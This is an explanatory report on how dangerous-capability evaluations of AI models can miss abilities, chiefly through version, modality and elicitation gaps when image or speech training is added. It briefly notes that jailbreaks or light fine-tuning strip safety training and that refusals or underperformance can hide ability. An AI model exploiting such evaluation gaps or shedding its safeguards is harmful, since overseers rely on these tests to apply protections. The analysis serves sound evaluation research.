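# Cross-modal capability transfer and the scope of dangerous-capability evaluations

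## What do dangerous-capability evaluations test, and what can they miss?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model could enable severe harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Developers run these tests before releasing their most advanced models and use the results to help decide which safeguards a model needs. Many of the tests consist of written questions and answers, but models now often take in pictures, sound and video too. Developers commonly add these kinds of input, called modalities, partway through training. A text test may miss an ability that appears only when the model is given a picture, and a test of an early version may miss whatever the model learned afterwards, from pictures or anything else. People worried about the first problem often describe the second instead, though the two have different remedies.

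### Abilities, thresholds and refusals

Evaluators concentrate on a few harms: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and AI systems that carry out AI research on their own. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes three common ways to test for them. The one that takes the fewest resources compares the new model with a model the developer has already judged safe to release. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology questions, for example, the developer may not test further. A more direct method tests for one skill that experts believe is a barrier to causing the harm, such as competence at the laboratory bench. The method that takes the most resources simulates a large part of the attack. Novices work through a mock version of its main steps,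 some with the model and some without, and evaluators measure how much the model helped.

All of these produce a score, which is only a proxy for harm. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reserves the word "dangerous" for skills that weaken a real constraint on a credible path to harm. It cites one study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet. But it also cites a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using mid-2025 models, that found no significant effect on whether people could complete the multi-stage work. This suggests that writing the protocol was not the hard part.

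Developers tie the scores to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's framework calls for added safeguards or review. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, lists twelve developers that have published such frameworks. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and sets each threshold at the minimum set of abilities a model would need for one of them. It also sets a slightly lower "alert threshold" because a model might otherwise cross the capability threshold between rounds of testing.

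Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published with the model, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help a person with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and deploy a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as past CB-1 but short of CB-2. For models past CB-1, it filters conversations in real time, controls who may bypass the filters, and protects the models against theft.

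If a model gets safeguards only when its score reaches a threshold, a score that is wrongly below the threshold is an especially serious error because the model never gets them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) calls this a false negative, which means that the dangerous ability exists but the evaluators do not detect it.

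Refusal is the most familiar cause of false negatives. Developers train their models to decline harmful requests, and a model that declines every question about weapons will score close to zero however much it knows. Users can bypass this safeguard with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat the safety training, or remove it with a little further training. The Frontier Model Forum points out that even people with few resources can do this. Developers therefore test versions called "low-refusal" or "helpful-only", which lack most or all of the trained reluctance. Anthropic reported results from two versions of Claude Opus 5 on a test of whether the model could run a covert influence campaign. The fully trained version refused, which did not show whether it had the ability. The helpful-only version fell well below the ability needed to run a campaign autonomously.

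Helpful-only versions are not always made from the final model. Refusals could have lowered Mythos 5.1's scores in expert red teaming (in which specialists try to extract dangerous help), trials with human participants, and the automated tests for CB-1, so several of the scores Anthropic published for these tests come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic describes the snapshot as representative. It observed that even this version occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks, but judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. That may well be right, but how well the scores apply to the released model also depends on how the model changed after the snapshot.

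### How a language model comes to take images

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through many layers of weights, the adjustable numbers that store what the model has learned. During pretraining, the developer adjusts the weights so that the model gradually gets better at predicting the next token in a very large amount of text. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training, which includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with a reward, turns the base model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent.

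To add image input to a language model, developers usually attach a second network, an image encoder, already trained to represent pictures. The encoder divides the picture into small square patches and produces a vector for each. A small connector then reshapes these vectors to fit the language model, which receives them in the same stream as the words. *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose patches are 14 pixels on a side and whose connector pools each two-by-two block of patches into one token. A picture of 448 by 448 pixels therefore yields 1,024 patches and enters the language model as 256 tokens, about the length of a long paragraph.

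The language model cannot interpret these tokens at first, and how it learns to do so matters a great deal for testing. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical training sequence for a family of vision-language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The developers began with a finished text model and a pretrained encoder, froze both, and trained only the connector on about 67 billion tokens of captioned pictures, visual knowledge and images of text. They then unfroze all the weights and trained the whole system on about a trillion tokens, including plain text to preserve the model's language skills. Next, they trained it on another trillion tokens with longer inputs and 100 billion more with very long ones. In post-training, they fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning, trained it to imitate stronger models, and used reinforcement learning.

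The joint stage alters the weights that the model also uses for text. In the training objective that Shapourian and colleagues give for models of this type, the model is given a picture and must predict the words that go with it, but never the image tokens, so each picture in the training data changes how the model produces text. They warn that two modalities with very different statistics can interfere when they share weights, and they gave their own model a small set of extra weights that operate only on image tokens. With speech, the damage to text performance can be severe. *Adapting Text LLMs to Speech via Multimodal Depth Up-Scaling* (2026) reports that fine-tuning every weight of two small language models on speech cut their average text scores by 22 and 33 points. Training on another modality might also improve text performance, which is called positive cross-modal transfer, but the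 evidence is mixed and needs separate treatment.

Some developers use native multimodal pretraining instead of adding images to a finished language model. *More Than Seeing* (2026) defines this as training a single model from scratch on interleaved text and images, which share its weights throughout. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), from researchers at Meta and Oxford, argues that adding images later forces visual information into a space already shaped by language. Shapourian and colleagues note, however, that native training needs far more paired images and text and can be unstable early on.

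A native model has no earlier version trained on language but not images, so evaluators can't test such a version by mistake, but they also can't compare the model before and after image training. To find out what the images contributed, a developer would have to train a second model without them.

At the opposite extreme, a developer can leave the language model entirely alone. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, joined an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion weights, by training an adapter of about 50 million weights between them. That is fewer than one weight for every ten thousand in the language model, and the language model's own weights never moved. On MMMU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with accompanying figures, the combined system answered 56.8% correctly. When the researchers withheld the images and gave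 it only the wording of the questions, it answered 42.3%. (Random guessing would give about 12%.)

Written prompts do not pass through the adapter, so the system performs the same on text as it did before, and old text tests remain valid for text. However, those tests do not cover the system's new ability to answer questions about pictures, which the text model could not take as input.

### A score with three inputs

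These cases are easier to compare with a little notation. Let C(v, m, e) be the score on some dangerous task, where:

- v is the version of the model, meaning one saved state of its weights;
- m is the modality in which the evaluator sets the task;
- e is the elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing time and fine-tuning that the evaluator uses to bring the ability out.

CSIS notes that a model's performance varies substantially with the prompts, tools, time and user skill involved, so a score is hard to interpret if it is reported without those details.

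Suppose the developer tested an early version v₀ in modality m₀ with elicitation e₀. What matters for safety is the score of the released version v₁, in the modality m₁ that would serve a malicious user best, with the strongest elicitation e₁ that such a user could realistically manage. The shortfall of the test is

C(v₁, m₁, e₁) − C(v₀, m₀, e₀).

Changing one input at a time splits this difference into three parts:

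- version gap: C(v₁, m₀, e₀) − C(v₀, m₀, e₀);
- modality gap: C(v₁, m₁, e₀) − C(v₁, m₀, e₀);
- elicitation gap: C(v₁, m₁, e₁) − C(v₁, m₁, e₀).

The intermediate scores cancel when one adds the parts together, so they always sum to the shortfall.

In an invented example, a company sets a threshold of 60 points on a test of some dangerous skill. It tests an early version of its model in text, with ordinary prompting. It then continues training, adds images and releases the result.

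| Version | Task set in | Elicitation | Score (invented) | Gap at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Text | Standard | 48 | |
| Released | Text | Standard | 55 | Version gap: 7 |
| Released | Images | Standard | 58 | Modality gap: 3 |
| Released | Images | Stronger | 66 | Elicitation gap: 8 |

The shortfall is 7 + 3 + 8 = 18 points. The company saw a score of 48 and believed it had 12 points to spare, but the released model can reach 66, which is 6 points over the line. Retesting the released version in text would have produced a 55, and repeating that test with images a 58, both still under the line. In this example, the company finds the problem only when it also tries harder to draw the ability out.

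The size of each gap depends on the order in which one changes the inputs. Suppose, again inventing a number, that the released version scores 60 in text with stronger elicitation. If the elicitation changes before the modality, the score goes from 55 to 60 and then to 66. The elicitation gap is now 5 instead of 8, and the modality gap is 6 instead of 3, but the total is the same. Stronger elicitation adds 3 more points with images than with text, perhaps because it includes a tool for enlarging part of a picture, and those 3 points come from the combination of the two changes. Three inputs can change in six orders, but if an early version cannot accept images, only the three orders in which the version changes before the modality are possible. Anyone who reports a modality gap should therefore also give the order, or at least the version and elicitation at which they measured it.

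Any of the gaps can also be negative. The speech models that lost 22 and 33 points in text had large negative version gaps, so an early text test would have overstated the final models' text ability. A negative gap can hide a positive one of similar size if the evaluator looks only at the total.

Two of the three inputs, the version and the elicitation, are hard to separate. Fine-tuning produces new weights, and so a new version, but evaluators also use it to elicit capabilities. Lee and colleagues trained their adapter further on 1,000 examples of a single skill, matching corresponding points in different pictures. The system's score on a separate test of the skill rose from 26.2% to 56.4%, with the language model and the encoder both fixed. If an evaluator does this to learn what a motivated user could achieve, it makes sense to count the 30-point gain as elicitation. If the developer does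 it and ships the result, the gain belongs to the version gap. The same researchers found that fine-tuning the adapter on immediate answers suppressed the language model's tendency to reason before answering, and that reinforcement learning restored it. The frozen weights had retained the ability throughout, so a tester who evaluated the system between the two stages would have underestimated it.

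Measuring the modality gap has a stricter requirement, that the task be the same in both modalities. Lee and colleagues' scores with and without images differ by 14.5 points, but removing the images also removes information needed for the answer, so the difference measures what the images contribute rather than the modality gap. A fair comparison would put the content of the picture into words, or print a written problem as an image, as Lee and colleagues did with 16,384 competition mathematics problems that they used for training. For some tasks no fair comparison exists. Someone who describes a photograph of a failed cell culture in writing has to decide which features to mention, and that decision may be most of the diagnosis. The written task is then easier, and a text test does not directly measure the ability to diagnose the failure from the photograph.

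Some dangerous-capability tests include images. Anthropic uses the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with pictures, and reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on it, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts.

### Where an ability was learned, and where it shows

Suppose a model gains some spatial understanding of laboratory equipment from millions of photographs, and this understanding is stored in weights it also uses for text. If an evaluator gives the released version a written question about assembling an apparatus and the understanding helps it answer, its score goes up. A text-only test can therefore register an ability learned entirely from pictures, because C(v₁, text, e) reflects everything in the released weights that can affect a written answer.

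If evaluators give the same written question to the version saved before image training began, the score cannot include abilities the model had not yet acquired. Better prompts or more computing time will not change that. This is a version gap, and it would exist even if the later training had consisted only of chemistry textbooks.

A text-only evaluation of the released version misses only the abilities that appear when the input is an image, so the complaint that it was "only in text" is weaker than it sounds. Evaluators can find those abilities by setting tasks with images. If the developer tested an earlier version, evaluators should first repeat the text test on the later one, which usually takes less work than writing image tasks because the questions already exist. How much of this is necessary depends on how the developer added image input. After joint training, evaluators need both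 the repeated text test and the image tasks. If the developer added an adapter to a frozen model, the old text scores still hold and evaluators need only the image tasks.

A developer's statement doesn't always make clear which version it tested. Google counts saved states as the same model if their basic abilities stem primarily from the same foundational training run, and it provides for further testing of new versions. This is a reasonable way to track products, but it means that "we evaluated the model" can be true of a state that later training changed, possibly with a stage of image training. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing a model identical or very similar to the one released. It says some developers are exploring a less demanding method, in which they evaluate a nearby snapshot and then use automated measurements to confirm that later changes stay within acceptable bounds.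 In April 2025 the Forum described these techniques as "not yet reliable", even for snapshots from nearby points in training. A joint training stage of a trillion tokens, like the one in Qwen3-VL, separates the text model from the released model by much more training than that.

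## Does training on images or sound improve text-only performance?

Training on images can raise a model's scores on written tests, lower them, or leave them unchanged. On MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 hard multiple-choice questions, one kind of visual training cut a small model's score by 26 points. Another research group used different visual training and raised the same model's score by 23 points. The images themselves probably account for little of this difference. In the experiment that best isolates their effect, images made almost no difference to average text performance, although they helped with some written problems that require spatial reasoning.

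An evaluator checking whether an earlier text-only test result still holds needs the total change in score, whatever caused it. To learn whether images themselves improve a model's performance on text, researchers have to separate the effect of the images from that of everything else in the same stage of training, and most of the studies don't.

### Text-only forgetting

Developers often finish a vision-language model with visual instruction tuning, fine-tuning it on questions about pictures with example answers. This can make the model worse at text, an effect that *Wings* (2024) calls "text-only forgetting". *Locate-then-Merge* (2025) compares the language models Llama 3 and Mistral before and after this stage. Both lost accuracy on most of the text benchmarks, with especially large drops on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems) and ARC-Challenge (school science questions).

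*Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning* (2024) compares several versions of LLaVA, an early open vision-language model, and finds that how much language reasoning declined after training on images depended more on the choice of language model than on the choice of visual data. Commonsense reasoning sometimes improved, and in 60% of these cases the researchers judged that a picture could have conveyed the relevant knowledge. This supports the idea that the model learned the knowledge from pictures only if the percentage is lower among questions that did not improve.

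Prior instruction tuning on text also affects how visual training changes a model's text ability. In *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (2024), instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Pythia lost little text ability during the visual stage, and sometimes gained some. Results for the base models varied more. The paper's explanation is that text and visual instruction tuning are similar. If so, a model may improve at text during a visual stage simply because it gets more practice at answering questions.

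Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing ordinary text into the visual training stage. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) describes Basque models trained on 173,000 examples, 17% of them text only. With the added text, the models lost less of their Basque text performance. When developers use this method, any later text score reflects the extra text as well as the images.

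Even training on examples with pictures is partly text training. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (Lee and Hwang, 2026) measured how much each picture helps a model predict the words of the example answer. In LLaVA-1.5's training data, pictures helped a lot with words such as "white" and "standing" but hardly at all with "of" and "the". People could answer some of the questions from common sense without looking at the picture.

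Lee and Hwang then trained LLaVA-1.5 7B on only the 70% of picture examples where the picture helped most, and within those only on the words it helped with. They compared this model with one trained on all the data:

- GSM8K: 15.33 with all the data, 14.99 with the selection;
- MMLU (general knowledge): 51.68 and 51.35;
- HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues): 76.09 and 76.11;
- TruthfulQA (avoiding common misconceptions): 45.86 and 46.01.

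These near-zero changes show that this selection of visual data is about as good for text as the full set. They don't show whether visual training leaves text ability intact, because both models had visual training and both trained on the same 40,000 or so text-only examples. Detecting forgetting would require the language model's score before any training on images, which the comparison doesn't include.

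### Gains from visual reasoning

The clearest reports of gains come from post-training on visual problems that require reasoning. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes a model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The team trained it with reinforcement learning on three kinds of visual task: locating and counting objects, reading charts and documents, and solving science and mathematics problems that require the image. After this stage, its scores on text benchmarks rose from 84.7 to 86.4 on MMLU-Pro, from 84.3 to 86.4 on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), and from 56.7 to 58.9 on LongBench v2 (questions about long documents).

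The gain on GPQA-Diamond amounts to only about four of its 198 questions. The gain on MMLU-Pro amounts to about 200 questions and is harder to attribute to chance. The study lacks a second copy of the model that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on text problems, and practice on any problems with checkable answers might have produced similar gains. The team suggests that visual training made the model less uncertain on text questions that resemble visual ones, such as those that involve counting or extracting structured information. This is plausible and would not require the model to have learned new facts from pictures.

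*Long Grounded Thoughts* (Acuna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger gain on a much smaller model. They built a dataset of more than a million questions about images, most with long worked solutions, and used it to train Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which takes text, images and audio. Its MMLU-Pro score rose 4.07 points, from 47.00 to 51.07. Fine-tuning on the worked solutions contributed 2.82 points, and preference training, in which the model learns to favor the better of two solutions, contributed the other 1.25.

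The gain is less robust than this result suggests. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a related model without audio, fine-tuning on the same million-example dataset added 3.67 points, but subsequent preference training or reinforcement learning erased that gain. LongPerceptualThoughts, an older dataset of only 30,000 visual examples, added almost as much, 3.62 points. The score fell by 9.20 points with Virgo, a dataset of about 19,000 examples that heavily emphasizes mathematics, and by 25.59 points with VLAA-Thinking, which has about 152,000 examples.

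The reasoning in the examples might explain this pattern, but the quantity of visual data clearly does not. To write the solutions, Acuna and colleagues had a vision-language model look at the image and attempt the problem. A text-only reasoning model then continued the attempt, working from a detailed caption and adding checks and corrections. Some of these text models, such as the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, were far stronger than the model being trained. The small model was therefore learning to imitate a strong text model's reasoning on questions about images. Habits such as breaking a problem into steps and checking the result would help on MMLU-Pro too.

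In a comparison on 750,000 examples, Acuna and colleagues found that only the long solutions gave consistent gains. Short solutions from the vision-language model alone gave worse results than answers with no reasoning. Training a second copy of the model on the same questions and solutions, with a caption in place of each image, would show what the images contributed.

The largest gain comes from *Vision-SR1* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning on about 47,000 examples from 24 visual benchmarks. The model describes the picture in words, reasons about the problem and answers, and earns a reward if the answer is right. It then answers again using only the question and its description, and earns a second reward if that answer is also right. For comparison, Li and colleagues trained models on the same data with Vision-R1, an earlier method that rewards only the first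 answer.

| Source | Starting model | Visual training | MMLU-Pro before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Team | Kimi K2.5, during post-training | Reinforcement learning | 84.7 | 86.4 | +1.7 |
| Acuna and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Own data: fine-tuning, then preference training | 47.00 | 51.07 | +4.07 |
| Acuna and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Own data: fine-tuning | 47.15 | 50.82 | +3.67 |
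| Acuna and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Own data: fine-tuning, then preference training | 47.15 | 47.07 | −0.08 |
| Acuna and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Virgo | 47.15 | 37.95 | −9.20 |
| Acuna and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VLAA-Thinking | 47.15 | 21.56 | −25.59 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Vision-R1 | 33.4 | 53.4 | +20.0 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Vision-SR1 | 33.4 | 56.1 | +22.7 |

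The two research groups' "before" scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B differ by almost 14 points, more than most of the gains in the table, although the model and benchmark have the same names. The likely reason is a difference in elicitation, either in the prompts or in how the groups extracted and graded answers. Li and colleagues also rewarded the model for following a required format. If the untrained model often reasoned badly under their prompt or gave its answer in the wrong format, this training could have raised its score substantially without adding any knowledge. Formatting problems could also explain some of the 26-point loss from VLAA-Thinking.

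Another complication is that Vision-SR1's second reward trains the model to reason from a written description without the picture, which Li and colleagues acknowledge implicitly rewards text-only reasoning. This reward cannot account for most of the gain, though, because Vision-R1 lacks it and still gained 20 points.

Li and colleagues write that multimodal reinforcement learning degraded performance on two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, but their scores are mixed. The 7B model's MATH-500 score fell from 73.4 to 70.8 with Vision-SR1 and to 68.2 with Vision-R1, or by 13 and 26 problems. The smaller drop could easily be chance. On GSM8K, the 7B model went from 86.0 to 87.6 with Vision-SR1 and to 85.5 with Vision-R1. The 3B model improved on both mathematics tests and both tests of general knowledge with both methods. Most of the evidence for damage is therefore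 the 7B model's drop on MATH-500.

### Taking out only the pictures

*More Than Seeing* compares pairs of native multimodal models trained identically, except that one model in each pair received the same blank token in place of every piece of every picture. The pairs came in six sizes, with 71 million to 3 billion weights active for each token. The full training data consisted of 250 billion tokens of plain text and 75 billion tokens of pictures with accompanying text.

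Both models in a pair were trained on the same text in the same order, with the same input length and amount of computation, so the design controls for these factors. It also controls for reasoning style, because any worked reasoning in the text was there for both models.

To compare them, the researchers used the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. They defined the effect of the pictures as

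(loss with blanks − loss with pictures) / loss with pictures,

so a positive number means that the pictures helped. For text that accompanied pictures, the effect grew from about 3% at the smallest computing budget to 8% at the largest. For plain text it stayed between −0.095% and +0.128%, with an average of −0.006%. The models' average scores on 15 text benchmarks were also nearly the same.

Spatial reasoning was the exception. On text-only problems, the largest model trained with pictures had its most sustained advantage in locating objects, navigating and planning a sequence of moves. Its advantage in geometry and physical common sense was less consistent. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) supports this finding, reporting that removing a visual component from a model's internal representations harmed performance on spatial text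 tasks but not on logical ones. Training on pictures can therefore improve a particular text ability while barely changing average text performance.

In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the plain text at 250 billion tokens and added up to 75 billion tokens of image-text material. Average text performance stayed about the same and written spatial reasoning improved, but the improvement could have come from the extra text rather than the images. They also estimated that a model trained with 30 multimodal tokens for every 100 text tokens needs 16.9% more computation to match the text loss of a model trained on text alone. With a fixed computing budget, adding images therefore somewhat reduces text performance.

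A developer who keeps all the text and adds the images on top, however, spends 30% more computation, which is more than the 16.9% needed. By this estimate, the mixed model does slightly better on text. It reaches the same text loss with about 10% less computation spent on plain text (1.169 / 1.30 ≈ 0.90). This saving probably comes from the captions and other writing in the image-text documents rather than from the pictures. *More Than Seeing* used the same proportions, and its models reached almost the same text loss when blanks replaced the pictures.

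Other pretraining experiments also found little benefit. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), adding visual tokens to a fixed amount of text made the model slightly better at predicting one collection of text and slightly worse at predicting another. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025), which covers small models with limited training data, concludes that multimodal data tends not to help on language-only benchmarks.

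The timing of the images may matter more. Kimi Team compared three training schedules with the same totals of text and visual tokens. The model scored 45.5 on text knowledge when images made up a tenth of the data from the start, 43.9 when they were introduced halfway through in a higher proportion, and 43.1 when they were concentrated in the last fifth of training. Text reasoning scores varied by less than a point. Every schedule included images, so the comparison does not show whether they helped or hurt overall. But adding images late, which gives a developer an earlier text-only version to test, produced the lowest text scores here.

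All these effects are small compared with the effect of further training in general. On the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many disciplines, Kimi K2.5 scored 31.5 and its predecessor, K2 Thinking, scored 23.9. To make K2.5, the developers took a nearly finished version of the underlying K2 model and trained it on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of text and visual data, with more emphasis on code, before new post-training. We can't tell from these two scores how much the images contributed. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who had tested only K2 Thinking would have missed the 7.6-point gain.

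### What the early comparisons left open

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave exam scores for the model with and without vision. On the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, the version with vision scored 163 out of 170 in the quantitative section and 169 in the verbal section, while the version without vision scored 157 and 165. Both scored 298 out of 400 on the bar exam. On the AMC 10, a high-school mathematics competition, the version with vision did worse, scoring 30 out of 150 against 36. Some of the exams contained figures that only the version with vision could see, so the differences in scores combine any effect of training on images with the advantage of seeing the figures. OpenAI also did not disclose how the training of the two versions differed.

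Also in 2023, Armen Aghajanyan and colleagues at Meta published scaling laws for models trained on mixtures of seven modalities, based on more than 250 training runs. They extended the usual formula with a term for how two modalities affect each other. The modalities compete for capacity in small models, but the competition shrinks as the model and the data grow, and can give way to mutual benefit. To test this, the researchers trained a model with 30 billion weights on speech and text, and it outperformed comparable models trained on either one alone. The later experiments with images showed neither strong competition nor a general benefit for text, but their largest models had only 3 billion active weights, so they do not rule out a benefit at larger scales.

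### Speech and video

The speech results conflict, but the models were also trained differently. The 30-billion-weight model learned speech and text together, whereas the two small language models had finished their text training before they were fine-tuned on speech, after which their text scores fell sharply. Forgetting is a greater risk in the second case because training on new data can overwrite what the model knew.

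Training on speech usually adds new content as well as a new format. *Multimodal View Training* (2026) describes a way to separate the two. The method trains a small set of added weights on the same written input presented as text, as synthetic speech and as a picture of the printed words, always with the same correct answer. The speech contains no facts that the text lacks, so if a model trained this way did better on text than one with the same amount of text-only training, the benefit would have to come from the change of format.

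Kimi K2.5's developers included video in the joint training, then extended the model's maximum input from 32,768 to 262,144 tokens using long videos together with long texts. They report that this stage improved its understanding of long texts. The long texts alone might have caused that improvement, and the report's results do not separate their effect from that of the videos.

### General skill and dangerous skill

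None of these before-and-after comparisons measured a dangerous capability. MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond include biology and chemistry, but only as general exam questions. A narrow ability can also improve while general scores stay flat, as spatial reasoning did. A stable average on text benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a particular dangerous skill has not changed.

Kimi Team came closest, testing the finished model on CyberGym, where it scored 41.3. In this benchmark, a model must find known vulnerabilities in real open-source software from a general description of the weakness. They published no CyberGym score from before the visual reinforcement learning, though they had evidently kept that version, since they ran three other text benchmarks on it. Testing it on CyberGym too would have shown whether this cyber skill rose along with general knowledge.

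## What does visual training change inside a language model?

Training on pictures can change how a language model solves problems written entirely in words. Two papers from 2026 looked for this change inside models. One found that a very small model got better at looking up linked facts in long lists, apparently because it began to match them by content rather than by position. The improvement was clear, but pictures may account for only part of it. The other found that large models trained on images rely on an internal distinction between text and images when they solve written spatial problems. Its experiments don't show whether visual training made those models better.

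### Linked facts in a long list

In *Seeing to Generalize*, Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) started from an odd result with Alibaba's Qwen models. They gave text-only models and their vision-language counterparts a long written list of statements such as "Mary lives in Paris" and asked where one of the people lived. A harder, two-step version also lists who likes which food and asks for the home city of the person who likes, say, oranges. The model must find that John likes oranges and then that John lives in Mumbai. Neither version involves pictures or requires knowledge of the world.

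The vision-language models did better than their text-only counterparts in all three generations of Qwen, especially on long lists. On one of the text-only tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 76.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.6% for Qwen3-8B. These scores are probably from the two-step version of the task, since Qwen3-VL still scored about 98% on the simpler version when given 400 statements.

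However, the two models differ in much more than visual training. Qwen3's final pretraining stage used texts of up to 32,768 tokens (*Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025), while Qwen3-VL's later long-input training used inputs of up to 262,144 tokens. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, training Qwen3-VL to imitate a stronger model used only text and improved its reasoning.

A list of 400 short statements takes up only a few thousand tokens, so it fit within Qwen3-8B's context window. But training on long inputs could have made Qwen3-VL better at searching them. *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context* (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B further training on long documents. Its average score on a test of finding and using information in long mixtures of text and images rose from 50.03 to 61.75. This 11.7-point gain is nearly as large as the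 13.4-point gap between the two Qwen models, and it did not involve adding a new modality.

Comparing released models from two other Qwen families also cannot show what the images contributed, because the models were trained on other data as well. The *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists plain text and long documents among the training data. The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a stage that combined 0.92 trillion text tokens with audio, images and video, followed by a stage with longer inputs.

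### The controlled experiment

Buzeta and colleagues therefore trained a 12-layer model from scratch on a similar two-step task. For example, the model might read that a circle is red and a triangle is green, then that the circle is item A and the triangle is item B, and have to say which item goes with red. It learned to answer perfectly for lists of up to eight shapes. On longer lists, which it had not seen in training, its accuracy averaged 37.2%.

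The researchers then replaced the written list of shapes with pictures, which a frozen image encoder converted into tokens. They left the rest of the problem as text. When they switched the model back to text after training on pictures, its accuracy on long written lists averaged 69.5%. The text-only model already had perfect accuracy on short lists, so a test using only short lists could not have detected any improvement.

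Pictures also make the input longer. One picture can take up 196 tokens, so the model gets practice at connecting tokens that are far apart. To measure this effect, Buzeta and colleagues put 100 meaningless tokens, which the model could not attend to, between the pairs in the written lists. Training on these padded lists raised the text-only model's accuracy to 57.5%, and the same padding raised the image-trained model's accuracy to 83.6%. They conclude that longer inputs explain some of the gain from pictures but not all of it.

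The paper's appendix gives the order of training, which makes the effect of the pictures look smaller:

| Training completed | Accuracy on long written lists |
|---|---|
| Text | 37.2% |
| Then text with padding | 57.5% |
| Then a simpler written exercise, pictures, and more text | 69.5% |
| Then text with padding again | 83.6% |

The image-trained model was a continuation of the padded-text model, so the relevant gain is 12.0 points, not 32.3. Even those 12 points include the effect of additional text training, and no comparison model received that training without the pictures. The estimate is also imprecise, because the two averages have standard errors of 6.8 and 3.3 points. If the runs were independent, the difference would be about 1.6 times its standard error. The pictures may well have helped, but this experiment doesn't establish by how much.

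### Matching by position or by content

To answer the question about red, the model has to connect "red" with "circle" and "circle" with "item A". Researchers call this binding, and a model can do it in more than one way.

With positional binding, the model tracks positions in the list. It encodes that red is in the third pair and, separately, that item A's shape is in the third pair, then selects item A because the positions match. It never represents "red circle" as a unit. This shortcut works for lists of familiar length but becomes unreliable when the list is longer than any in training.

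In symbolic binding, the model passes content from one token to another. The token for "circle" takes on the color red, the token for item A copies that color, and the model chooses the item marked red. Some of the image-trained models used shape instead of color as the link. Symbolic binding doesn't depend on counting positions in either case, so it can work on longer lists.

Buzeta and colleagues suggest that pictures stop the model from relying on the positional shortcut because the objects in them have no fixed order. A red circle means the same thing in any corner, so its location doesn't help the model find the answer. The model has to match by content, and it continues to do so when it returns to text. The experiment does not test this hypothesis directly. Another possibility is that the image encoder helps by delivering color and shape together, since the same patch shows both.

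To find out which method a model uses, the researchers used activation patching, following Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it processes an input. The experimenter runs the model on two texts, copies activations from the second run into the first, and observes how the answer changes. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give this example:

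| Place in list | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

Without patching, the model answers "tea" to the first text. Suppose the experimenter copies in activations from the second run, where the question was about Ann. If those activations encode a place in the list, they point to the second pair, and the answer becomes "jam". If they encode the name Ann, the answer becomes "ale". The answer can also become "pie", which indicates a third method, called reflexive binding, in which the model stores a pointer directly to the answer.

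In the small models, patching showed that the text-only model relied almost entirely on position, and padding moved it only slightly toward content. The image-trained model relied mainly on content. The simpler written exercise before the image training may have caused part of this switch, because in it the model practiced linking colors with shapes directly, by naming the shape that goes with a given color or the reverse. The paper reports patching results from before this exercise and after the image training, but none from between them.

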